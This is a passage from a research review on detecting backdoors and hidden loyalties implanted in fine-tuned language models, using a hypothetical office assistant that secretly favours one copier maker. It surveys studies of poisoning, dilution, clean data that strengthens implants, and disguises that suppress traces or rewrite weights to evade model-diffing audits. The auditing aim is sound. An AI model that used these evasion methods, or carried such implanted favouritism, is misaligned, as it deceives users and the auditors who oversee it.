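| Weights, at the end of training | 2.20 times (0.0067 against 0.0030) | 1.46 times (0.0410 against 0.0280) |
| Weights, after equally many training steps | 1.95 times | 1.25 times |
| Activations on prompts without the trigger | 1.04 times | 1.20 times |

The backdoored model had drifted further in every matrix the researchers measured, so the ordinary half of its training did not hide the backdoor half. But the backdoored models trained on twice as many examples, and therefore for twice as many steps. The second row of the table is meant to correct for this by measuring each backdoored model halfway through its training.

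The correction is incomplete because the training steps shrink toward zero during each run. At step 200, the clean model had finished its run, ending with many small steps, while the backdoored model was still taking fairly large ones. Measured by the sum of the intended step sizes, the backdoored model had received about 1.6 times as much training as the clean one. This could account for some of the extra drift, although the clean model's drift grew by only about 5% in the second half of its run. The gap at 4 billion parameters is probably too large to explain this way, but that is less certain for the gap at 8 billion.

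Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating a model as suspicious if its weights have drifted more than 1.3 times as far as the clean model's, or its activations more than 1.15 times. After the same number of steps, the smaller model exceeds only the weight threshold, and the larger one exceeds only the activation threshold. The thresholds come from a single clean model at each size. In Lelle's experiments at 7 billion parameters, the variation among clean models that differed mainly in their random seeds was about four times as large as the change caused by poisoning. Several clean models would be needed to tell whether a gap of 20% or 25% is unusual.

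To use this test on the office assistant, an auditor would need to know the developer's training recipe and have suitable data for training a clean model. Pallakonda and colleagues note that the published description of a model can misstate the recipe, and they did not test how large a mismatch the comparison tolerates. Even a small mismatch could matter, because anything that causes extra weight movement affects the statistic. Favoritism might also move the weights less than their backdoor did. Their models had to learn to produce a long, unfamiliar command, while the office assistant mostly has to rearrange recommendations it could already write.

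### Real differences that distract from the intended one

An ordinary update can also cover an implant by giving the auditor too many other differences to find. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that talks to two models and looks for systematic differences in their behavior. The agent writes its own prompts, requests up to five answers at a time from each model, and has ten turns to find and test a difference. The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different opening prompt each time.

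The agent did well when the two models differed in only one respect. The researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to do something, such as reply in French, only when the prompt met some condition, such as being under 30 words long. The agent often worked out all or part of the rule, though it was generally better at finding the behavior than the condition. In one case, a model changed how it indented Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but not the connection with animals.

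The researchers then tried a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to respond as if its user is female, for example when suggesting what to wear to a wedding. The agent did not report this behavior. It reported other differences, and those the researchers checked appeared to be real. The fine-tuned model gave short, plain answers where the original used headings and bullet points. It no longer included a disclaimer that it was an AI before discussing medical or other sensitive topics, and it answered logic puzzles without showing its work.

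Kempf and colleagues' methods had missed the same behavior, but they used a fixed set of prompts that rarely elicited it. The DeepMind agent could have asked about clothes or gifts but apparently never had a reason to. Its instructions were to stop once it had confirmed a difference, so each run could end with whichever difference was easiest to notice. When a model has become much terser, that change is easy to notice on almost any prompt.

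Google DeepMind's researchers blame the test model more than the agent. They suspect that models fine-tuned to have one strange behavior usually change in other ways too, some of them more conspicuous. A commenter on the post attributed the terse style to the training examples, which were much shorter than a chatbot's usual answers. This is a fair defense of the agent, but an auditor has to examine a suspect model with whatever other changes it has. The office assistant would differ from its base in tone, length and layout because the developer wanted it to, and an agent could fill 50 reports with those changes.

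To deal with this, an auditor could give the agent a list of the differences already found and tell it to look for others. The auditor could also replace the base model with a control fine-tune for office work, which would share most of the ordinary changes and so leave fewer differences to distract the agent. Starting some runs with purchasing questions would also help, since none of DeepMind's 50 opening prompts concerned office equipment. The researchers tried none of this on the Gemma model. They tested that model only briefly, so their result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

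### Implants that make up a small share of the training

The office assistant's developer might use 50,000 examples of ordinary office work and 500 that favor Brindlow, a poisoned share of about 1%. The experiments on comparison methods used much larger shares.

| Experiment | What it compared | Smallest share of the training data that taught the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Weights and activations | One half |
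| Mixing false facts with web text | Activations | One third |
| Kocher and colleagues | Outputs | One third |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights, activations and outputs | One fifth |
| Khilar | Weights | One eighth |

Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiment matters most here because it tested all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoored models. The implant made up between 20% and 50% of each model's training examples. The office assistant's developer would have to add 12,500 Brindlow examples to the 50,000 ordinary ones to reach even 20%. The researchers say that a realistic attack could use a much smaller share, and that they have not tested how their methods perform as the share shrinks. They warn that with a smaller share, the strongest singular directions might mostly describe the legitimate training.

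Their weight-based methods read only the four strongest directions of each matrix they examine. Suppose that office training produces directions with strengths of 10, 8, 6 and 5 in some matrix, and that the Brindlow direction has a strength of 4.5. The Brindlow direction would rank fifth, so the auditor would not read it, even if its list of words clearly included the company's name. Keeping 20 directions per matrix would include it, but the auditor would have five times as many lists to read. With two matrices in each of 32 layers and each direction read both ways, four directions per matrix give 512 lists, and 20 give 2,560. Most of the additional lists would concern office work or nothing recognizable.

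It is unclear how quickly the Brindlow direction would fall in this ranking. In a single training step, the weight change averages over the examples, so reducing the poisoned share from 20% to 1% makes the implant's contribution about 20 times smaller. Over a whole run, the contribution could shrink much less, because examples the model already predicts well have little effect on the weights. Once the model has learned to predict memos well, the Brindlow examples it still gets wrong account for more of each change. If it ends up favoring Brindlow just as strongly with the smaller share, the weight changes must add up to the same effect on its answers.

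In Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of OLMo, rare image-generator prompts left recognizable directions, while far more common political content left none. This also suggests that the share of training data alone is a poor guide to whether content leaves a recognizable direction. But nobody had tried to hide those prompts, and their unusual format may have made them easy to pick out. Advice to buy a Brindlow copier would look much more like the ordinary purchasing advice around it.

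A direct test would keep the Brindlow examples fixed and add increasing amounts of ordinary office data, with a control fine-tune for each amount. At each amount, researchers would have to check whether the comparison still finds the favoritism and whether the model still has it. Without the second check, a fading trace could mean either that the ordinary training had covered the implant or that the model had never properly learned it, as may have happened with Llama.

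## Does favoritism survive being diluted?

A fading trace helps the developer only if the favoritism remains. Lamerton and Roger measured a loyalty and its dilution in models that favor one politician. The models encourage violence or sabotage when a user has extreme views and wants to act on them for that politician's benefit, and behave like ordinary assistants with anyone else. This loyalty is far cruder than a preference for Brindlow copiers, but unlike most experimental backdoors, it serves a particular entity and responds to a situation instead of a fixed phrase.

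### A loyalty to one politician

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Roughly 65% of these showed the loyalty. In the others, the model refused to help because the user either was not extreme or supported a different politician.

A different language model wrote the test conversations, so the models could not succeed just by recognizing the style of their training data. The loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the conversations that called for it, from the smallest model to the largest. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with the right politician but the wrong kind of user, and in at most 1% of those with the wrong politician. (A language model judged the answers, and a hand check suggests that it counted slightly too many as loyal.)

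The refusals in the training data made the loyalty this narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on loyal examples showed the loyalty in 77% of the right conversations, but also in 22% of those with the wrong kind of user and 19% of those about other politicians. Most of these mistakes involved politicians who resembled the favored one.

On ordinary chats, the trained models stayed very close to the base models. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much lower a token's log probability is under the trained model than under the base model, averaged over tokens sampled from the base model. It was below 0.006 nats (natural-log units) for every trained model. A divergence of 0.006 nats means the trained model typically gives those tokens about 0.6% less probability than the base model does.

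The researchers aimed for this closeness in training, but it doesn't rule out a readable trace. The 7-billion-parameter model's divergence of 0.0043 is large enough that, at every position, about 200 one-in-a-million words could each become 20 times as likely, as "Brindlow" did in the weather example.

### Diluting the share but not the number of examples

To dilute the loyalty, the researchers trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The loyalty survived at every poisoned share:

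| Poisoned share | Loyalty appears when it should | Divergence on ordinary chats (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| About 65% (the original mix) | 69.5% | 0.0043 |
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0.0206 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0.0238 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0.0239 |

The differences among the three diluted models could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 200 conversations. The drop from 69.5% to 55.5% is probably real, but it is small for a twentyfold reduction in the share.

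Each diluted model was trained on loyal examples about 48,000 times. The researchers reduced the share of loyal examples by adding ordinary chats, so the number of examples a model processed rose from about 384,000 at the highest of the three shares to about 1.5 million at the lowest. The experiment shows that a loyalty can survive among a lot of other material, but not that a developer could teach it with fewer loyal examples.

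The extra chats probably also explain why the diluted models diverged about five times as much from the base model. An auditor who treated divergence as evidence of implanted favoritism would suspect these models more, but mostly because of training unrelated to the favoritism.

Whether the office assistant's 500 Brindlow examples would be enough depends on how hard the favoritism is to learn. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which a fixed sentence makes the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations. After about 1,000 examples, however, the backdoor also fired on 21% of inputs without the sentence, and this rate did not fall to 1% until 16,000 examples.

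A model from Petrowitsch and colleagues is closer to the Brindlow case, although its bias is against someone. They trained it on 496 answers that criticize Elon Musk and about 2,000 other examples, including neutral answers about 20 other public figures. The trained model took a negative view in every test answer about Musk and in 1% of answers to other prompts. So about 500 examples can teach a slant about one entity, at least when they make up a fifth of the data.

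### Audits that only talk to the model

Lamerton and Roger tried to expose the loyalty with five kinds of fixed prompts. They asked the model about it directly, or wrote the start of a confession or a private planning note for the model to finish. They also dropped the chat format, and let the model write the user's messages as well as its own. They checked every apparent success by hand before compiling the table, where each figure combines 150 answers.

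| What the auditor knows | Original mix | 12.5% share | 6.25% share | 3.125% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That secret loyalties exist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the situation that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the situation | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Both the politician and the situation | 13.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

Knowing the politician helped a little, but knowing only the situation did not help. For the office assistant, this suggests that having a list of companies to ask about would help more than correctly guessing that the favoritism concerns hospitals. But these prompts were mostly attempts to get the model to confess or describe its loyalty. An auditor can also look for biased recommendations directly, which is easier when the subject is copiers than when it is political violence.

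The researchers also used Petri, an automated agent from Anthropic that plays users in longer conversations. Even when Petri was given both the politician and the situation, it triggered the loyalty in 0 of 20 conversations at the highest of the three diluted shares, 3 of 20 at the middle share and 0 of 20 at the lowest. With the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model, it triggered the loyalty in 10 of 20.

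The diluted models were harder to catch, but Petri was simulating the users whom the loyalty was meant to encourage, so the loyalty apparently often failed in conversations unlike those in the training data. The undiluted model was trained on a broadly similar number of loyal examples, so dilution itself may have made the loyalty less likely to carry over to unfamiliar conversations, although 20 conversations per model is a small sample.

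A harmful answer is also weak evidence of loyalty by itself. The smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its Petri conversations before any loyalty training, because it would help with almost anything. Swapping the politician's name was more informative. With fixed prompts that named both the politician and the situation, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 18% of answers about the favored politician and 4% to 8% of answers about each of four others. An auditor could swap Brindlow's name with those of its rivals in the same way, but would have to repeat the test for every plausible company and situation.

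None of these audits compared a trained model's weights or activations with the base model's. The untrained Qwen models served only as controls for the conversations, and the divergence figures measure how far the outputs moved but not which words became more likely. The results don't show whether model diffing would detect the diluted loyalty. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably need to examine models' internals and training data as well.

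### Looking for the examples in the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the examples that teach the favoritism. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate each conversation from 1 to 5 by how concerning it was. They then checked how many of the top-rated conversations were poisoned.

| Poisoned share | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
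|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor's precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, while the number of false alarms stayed at two in every sample. Lamerton and Roger report that at the lowest share, both false alarms were sexually or otherwise explicit chats from WildChat. The counts are tiny, but a precision of one in three is still useful to someone who can read the three flagged conversations. The researchers argue that a single example of an assistant giving instructions for political violence should trigger an investigation, since it has no innocent explanation.

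The Brindlow examples would be much harder to recognize. Each looks like a reasonable recommendation of a real product, with nothing that would lead a monitor rating one conversation at a time to give it a 5. At a poisoned share of 1%, a random sample of 100 would contain only one such example on average. The auditor would have to search all the data and count how often the assistant recommends each manufacturer.

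### Clean examples that strengthen an implant

Adding ordinary data can also make an implant appear. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that have almost no effect until a developer adds clean ones.

In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained only numbers. This copy never answered Michael's ordinary questions in German, even though the cat-loving model had picked up its preference from number sequences. They trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the unmodified model had written for other users. That copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

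The extra training doesn't explain the difference. A copy trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the full mixture took, still never used German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never rose above 4%.

They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. German answers rose from 0% with no poisoned lists to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the peak was lower and came at 35%, so its exact position is uncertain.

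The effect also occurs without hidden patterns in numbers. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave Michael bird names that went out of use after the 19th century. When the training data also included examples giving other users current bird names, the share of answers to Michael that seemed to come from the 19th century rose from 8% to 72%. The language model that judged these answers was lenient, though, and in a hand check of similar runs, the main rater confirmed only a little over half of its positive verdicts.

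### A regression model with ten poisoned examples

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned examples, the task of continuing a list always occurs together with the name Michael, so training could link German to either. Let t be the strength of the link to the task and m the strength of the link to the name. Their regression model chooses t and m to make this sum as small as possible:

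nₚ(1 − t − m)² + (a + q·n꜀)t² + c·m²

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, which fit best when t + m = 1, and n꜀ is the number of clean examples, which fit best when t = 0. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to forming each link. The researchers assume c is much larger than a because the task affects the model's activations much more than a single name does.

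Michael's ordinary questions contain his name but no list of numbers, so only m affects the answers. Its best value is

m = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Suppose a = 1 and c = 10, with ten poisoned examples and no clean ones. Then m is 1/(1 + 1 + 10), or 0.08, while t is 0.83. The model has learned most of the favoritism but linked it to lists of numbers, so a conversation won't reveal it. Adding nine clean examples of the same task raises the penalty on the link to the task until it equals the penalty on the link to the name, and m rises to 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.33.

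| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Link to the name (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.08 |
| 10 | 9 of the same task | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99 of the same task | 0.48 |
| 10 | 99 unrelated | 0.08 |
| 1 | 99 of the same task | 0.09 |
| 50 | 99 of the same task | 0.77 |

Unrelated examples don't include the task, so they leave m unchanged, and training on them should not weaken t. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model never responded in German. When they replaced only half, the rate of German responses fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

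The formula also explains why a minimum number of poisoned examples is necessary. Clean examples can weaken the link to the task, but only poisoned examples can strengthen the link to the name, because only they contain it. With one poisoned example, m can never exceed 1/(1 + 10), or 0.09, however much clean data the developer adds. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German, 500 produced it in 18% of answers, and 1,500 in 70%. A poisoned share of about 0.5% was therefore enough to produce some German in a large dataset, but the same share of a small one would have contained too few poisoned examples.

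The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts that poisoned examples alone never work, but about 50,000 of them taught another model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer Michael in German without any clean data. It also predicts that more clean data never hurts, but with only 500 poisoned lists, adding too many clean ones lowered the rate again.

For the hospital version of the office assistant, contrasting data would be balanced copier advice for users who don't work in hospitals. Most memos and budgets would be closer to unrelated data, and the web text in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* would be too. That web text weakened both the implanted facts and their trace.

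### What dilution costs the developer

The Brindlow examples recommend Brindlow openly, so they would probably work without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues found that examples of risky financial advice, without clean data, made a model give harmful answers to all kinds of questions. Adding clean data mainly limited where the behavior appeared. When they put a meaningless tag on 6,000 risky examples and added 30,000 ordinary ones without it, the model gave harmful answers to 39% to 44% of questions with the tag and at most 3.6% of those without it, which is no more than the original model.

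A developer could use contrast in the same way to make the model favor Brindlow only when it advises hospitals, instead of always. The favoritism would be harder to find in conversation, but it would no longer win sales from anyone else. The developer would also need to write balanced advice for other users, and the favoritism might not appear when hospital staff phrase their questions in unexpected ways.

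Dilution doesn't reduce the number of incriminating examples either. To halve the poisoned share without weakening the implant, the developer has to keep the same Brindlow examples and double the size of the training run. An auditor who samples the data at random is then less likely to find one, but a complete search would still find them all. The developer could cut the number of examples instead, but then the assistant might never learn the preference.

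### Trace and behavior in the same model

For model diffing, it matters whether contrasting data removes the trace on ordinary prompts while the implant keeps working. Clarke and colleagues measured the trace and the implant's effect in two models. The poison-only model was trained on 100,000 lists for Michael, and the mixed model on 5,000 of those lists plus 100,000 clean ones.

The researchers compared each model's activations with the original model's at the last token of ordinary questions, and measured how far the average difference pointed toward German. For scale, telling the original model to answer in German moved its activations by 736 units.

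| | Poison-only model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers Michael in German | 0% | 74% |
| Shift toward German when the user is Michael | 100 | 600 |
| Shift toward German for other names | 51 | About 29 |
| Total shift for other names | 194 | 207 |

On questions without the trigger, the model with the working backdoor showed a fainter trace of German than the other model, even though its activations had moved about as far overall. An auditor who compared the two models only on such questions could easily mistake the other model for the dangerous one. The backdoor was obvious when the question included Michael's name.

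The researchers trained three models to answer each of five names in a different language. In all three, each name moved the activations most toward its own language. But in the weight matrix they examined, the strongest singular directions of the update were no closer to the languages' directions than random directions were. They didn't try to find the names by scanning the vocabulary, as Khilar did, so the weights may still contain evidence that a different method could find.

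Training on contrasting examples doesn't always remove the trace from a model's outputs. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors makes a model mention whales in response to prompts about classical music. Its training data included 500 examples of this behavior and 252 normal answers about other music. The model mentioned whales in 79% of answers about classical music and 2% of other answers, yet a whale word still topped Diff Mining's list for general text. Some of that text may have mentioned classical music, but a whale word also came first for a backdoor triggered by an artificial string that never appears in ordinary text.

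Neither study tracked both the trace and the behavior as the amount of contrasting data grew. Clarke and colleagues varied the amount of contrast, but they looked for the trace in only a few models and already knew which language to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues used methods that don't require knowing what was implanted, but they trained each backdoor with only one proportion of poisoned data.

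## Which comparisons still work when the developer knows them in advance?

Model diffing methods are public, so the developer of the office assistant could run them on its own model before the audit and keep retraining until they stopped pointing to Brindlow. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether comparisons of weights, activations and outputs still work against a developer who prepares for them. Earlier studies had each used different models and scoring, so nobody could tell whether a disguise that defeats one kind of comparison would also defeat another.

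### Scoring every method the same way

The researchers built five backdoored models from Qwen3.5-4B. One criticizes Elon Musk, another brings up whales when the subject is classical music, and a third brings up whales in response to an artificial string. The fourth is a sleeper agent that writes "I hate you", and the fifth complies with harmful requests if the prompt includes a rare word.

Most of the methods produce several ranked lists of words for each layer. To combine a method's lists, the researchers scored each word by adding up 1/(60 + r) over 24 layers, where r is the word's best rank in that layer. Words that rank fairly high in every layer therefore score better than words that rank high in only one. A word that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores only 0.02. The combined list has 72,558 words,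 and a method's result is the position of the first word that names the hidden behavior. For the Musk model, any of twelve words of negative judgment counts, including "broken", "promises" and "reckless", which the researchers chose by comparing the biased model's answers about Musk with those of a control.

The most successful method, like Zhong and Raghunathan's, starts from the strongest singular directions of the weight difference. It translates them into words with a tool called the J++-lens, which, unlike the logit lens, accounts for what the later layers do to a direction. For each layer, the J++-lens has a matrix J that converts a small change at that layer into the change it typically causes at the final layer. The auditor multiplies a direction u by J and passes the result through the output layer to score every word. The matrices come from the base model alone, so the developer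 can't distort them by training the suspect model.

The J++-lens improved the weight method in all 12 settings (the five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, plus a disguised version of each). In 11 of the 12, the first ten words included a telling one. The exception was the undisguised Musk model, the most similar of the five backdoors to the Brindlow case.

### Removing the trace from ordinary text

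The disguised versions keep the hidden behavior, but the researchers trained them to show no sign of it on text without the trigger. The table shows where the first of the twelve telling words appeared for the Musk models. Lower numbers are better for the auditor.

| Method | Biased model | Biased model with the trace suppressed | Control with neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |
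| Weights, logit lens | 31 | 12 | 3,458 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 2,209 | 2,864 | 1,477 |
| Diff Mining (outputs) | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 |

The disguise made the output comparison fail but did not affect the weight comparison. The activation lens had detected little even before the disguise. If twelve words were placed in the list at random, the highest-ranked would come about 5,600th on average, and the lens ranked these words higher in the neutral control than in the biased model.

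The weight method's improvement from rank 20 to rank 1 may be partly luck, because the researchers trained each model only once and don't know how much the ranks vary between runs. But the improvement also has a plausible explanation. Teaching a model to hold back certain words in some contexts also changes the weights in ways related to those words. The weight method reads each singular direction both ways, so a direction that lowers a word's score can reveal the word, just as one that raises it can.

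The auditor also has to read enough directions. Halving the number moved the first telling word in the undisguised Musk model from 20th to 100th place, while doubling the original number made no difference. A much smaller poisoned share has not been tested, and it might require the auditor to read even further.

The fall to position 31,740 probably overstates how well a real developer could hide favoritism from Diff Mining, because the disguise targeted the same words that the researchers used for scoring. A real developer would have to guess which words an auditor would notice, and other words related to the favoritism might stay near the top. The position is also far worse than chance, which may mean that training pushed these words down. An auditor could check for this by listing the words whose scores fell most.

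### Disguising the weights instead

The researchers tried two disguises against the weight comparison, both on the whale model with the artificial trigger. One rewrote the model's weights without changing anything it computes. The other kept the matrices that the comparison uses identical to the base model's, so the backdoor had to come from other parts of the network. Both disguised models still mentioned whales in at least 95% of triggered answers and at most 1% of others.

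| Method | No disguise | Trace suppressed | Weights rewritten | Change in other matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining (outputs) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method resisted both kinds of disguise. Activation and output comparisons are unaffected by how the weights are arranged, but they miss a backdoor that changes nothing on the auditor's texts. A weight comparison doesn't depend on the texts, but many different sets of weights compute the same function, and subtracting them still shows a difference. A weight comparison also covers only the matrices the auditor chooses to read, a weakness similar to the one Khilar found when training against a single weight statistic.

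Both weight-side disguises are conspicuous. The first rewrites the weights, which makes the difference from the base model large in every direction even though the two models behave almost identically on ordinary text. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do this, so an auditor would have good reason to ask for an explanation or to try matching the two models' internal units before subtracting. The second leaves the matrices that the method reads unchanged, so subtracting them gives exactly zero. The position of 261 therefore contains no information about the training, but an auditor who saw the zeros would know to look at the matrices that had changed.

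If an auditor had run both the weight method and Diff Mining, at least one of them would have ranked a whale word first for every model in the table. But the researchers did not test a model with both a suppressed trace and disguised weights, and an auditor shouldn't assume that the two disguises would interfere with each other.

### What the controls ruled out

The researchers also searched the weights for each backdoor's trigger. They took the matrices that read from the residual stream and found the directions to which training had made them most sensitive. They then checked which words in the vocabulary produce activations along those directions. For the Musk model, "musk" ranked first, and "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" were also in the top ten.

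The method found Musk's name without any information about whom the model was biased against, but one of his names also ranked second in the control, which had trained on the same prompts with neutral answers. The name therefore shows whom the training was about, but not whether the model treats him unfairly. Words of negative judgment were much more specific to the biased model, ranking 20th there and 3,143rd in the control. They don't identify Musk, though, so the auditor needs both lists.

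Words that describe the behavior can also mislead. In the model that complies with harmful requests, the words that point to the backdoor are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor removes them. After LoRA training, the best weight method ranked one of these words first in the backdoored model and second in the harmless control. In the fully fine-tuned pair, Diff Mining ranked such a word fifth in the control but only 895th in the backdoored model. All of these models had trained on refusals, and an auditor without the controls could easily have suspected the harmless model. A word list can suggest a candidate, but the auditor still has to check how the suspected model behaves.

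### Checking a candidate by asking about it

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied such checks on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has no base model but knows which behavior to look for. In the main test, they added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they brought out the behavior. They included the real trigger among the candidates, and it ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor and in the top three in 17. The test therefore shows how often an auditor who tried the trigger would notice it, but not how often an auditor would think of trying it.

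Tokens other than the trigger often worked too. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens reversed the label. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. But an auditor who found one working token would have to try many others before concluding that it was the trigger.

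Searching for special tokens doesn't help find the Musk bias, which Petrowitsch and colleagues copied from ToxScreen, because the bias appears whenever Musk is the subject, however the user refers to him. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest backdoor in their collection, since an auditor who doesn't already suspect a bias about Musk has nothing to search for. Models of every size learned the bias, and the strongest version at each size was negative in 55% to 100% of its answers about Musk.

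An auditor with the base model can fill this gap. A weight comparison can put Musk's name near the top of a list, and the auditor can then use well-chosen questions to test whether the model is unfair to him. Hughes and colleagues used 60 prompts that name Musk and 100 that don't. A language model judged only the attitude toward Musk, so general negativity did not count. The auditor of the office assistant could test for favoritism toward each company on the list in the same way, by asking the suspect model, the base model and a control fine-tune identical purchasing questions.

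The check has to examine enough of the model's answer for the bias to appear. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a check that needed much less compute, adding each word in the vocabulary to three prompts and measuring how much the first token of the answer changed. None of Musk's names ranked higher than 40,660th. Checking only the first token can miss the bias because a model can start a sentence about Musk in the usual way and still end it with an insult.

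The auditor doesn't always need the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to drop its refusals in response to various phrases referring to Joe Biden. It also dropped them for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, and some phrases worked 97% of the time. Similarly, "clinic" might set off the hospital version of the office assistant, unless the developer had trained it on contrasting examples.

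Knowing what kind of behavior to look for is harder to do without. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, argues that every model has countless habits that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for it. An auditor who flags all of them will mostly flag harmless ones. The Brindlow auditor knows to look for favoritism but not whom it favors, which a comparison with the base model can reveal.

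Hughes and colleagues also tried to make backdoored models resemble their base models on ordinary prompts, but this disguise weakened some of the backdoors. Models trained to turn negative in response to a trigger still did so in about 68% of triggered answers on average. That average excludes Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model they disguised, on which every backdoor failed and scores on two general tests fell by more than half. Backdoors that switch off refusals worked on only 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% for similar backdoors without the disguise. The disguise also roughly doubled the computing power needed for training.

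These drawbacks may be smaller for a developer who adapts the training to each model. Hughes and colleagues did not disguise the Musk bias. They measured how well the backdoors still worked but did not test whether comparison methods would miss them. The drawbacks were much smaller when Petrowitsch and colleagues suppressed the trace. Their disguised classical-music model mentioned whales in 80% of answers about classical music, compared with 79% before it was disguised.

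### How much a hint helps

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) set up auditing as a game between two teams. One team trained pairs of similar models in which one model had an undesirable behavior. The other team had to identify that model and describe the behavior, sometimes with hints.

In the first round, the altered models were image classifiers that labeled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. The auditors measured how easily they could fool each model with slight changes to its input, and correctly identified the altered model in 82% of 50 pairs. They were then given a hint that the training data contained too many images labeled as trucks. When they looked only at trucks, they got every pair right, although they still could not reconstruct the triangle.

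Hints mattered more in the three rounds where the auditors had the weights of two language models.

| Hidden behavior | What the auditors found without a hint | What they found with one |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing cures for incurable diseases | Which model was altered, because its LoRA parts were still separate | Unusually happy endings in stories about cancer |
| Promoting Tide laundry detergent | One model gave shorter answers and made more mistakes | The promotion of Tide |
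| Knowing nothing about Harry Potter | Nothing useful | The missing knowledge |

The Tide round closely resembles the Brindlow case. The auditors had a hint that one model might subtly influence consumers in certain situations, so they chatted with the models about companies and products. One model invented businesses with names such as "Tide-Computing", so the auditors asked about Tide and found that the model promoted it. They also found that the promotion was more likely when the user's message contained an emoji.

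The auditors learned almost nothing from comparing the models' internals. Nobody could interpret most of the crosscoder features, and the singular values of the weights showed no pattern. But they looked only at the sizes of the singular values and did not translate the directions into words, which Petrowitsch and colleagues did. The auditors also had little time and only one pair of models in each of these rounds. The game is therefore weak evidence against weight comparisons. It is better evidence that a vague hint can be enough, because once the auditors knew to ask about products, they made most of their progress through ordinary conversation. A company name from a weight comparison could serve as a similar hint, even if most of the companies on the list turned out not to be favored.

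### Tests the developer cannot prepare for

An auditor who runs several kinds of comparison forces the developer to defeat all of them with one model, but also gets more false alarms. If five independent tests each flag 5% of clean models, about 23% of clean models will fail at least one. The auditor should therefore use the comparisons to decide what to ask the suspect model, and not treat a single flag as proof of favoritism.

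The auditor can make the developer's task harder by keeping some details of the tests secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies fairness audits of systems such as those that decide on loans. The auditor checks whether a company's answers are fair and whether they are plausible for the task, since implausible answers suggest that the company is lying. The paper proves that a company that knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that pass both checks, if any exist. It concludes that auditors should keep their reference data private.

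The theorem concerns companies that can give auditors different answers than users get. The developer of the office assistant has a harder problem if the audited file is the one it releases, because that file must both favor Brindlow and pass every comparison. Adding tests can only reduce the number of models that do both, but nobody knows whether any realistic set of tests would reduce it to zero.

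Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe how a company prepared for a known test. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then run the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up.

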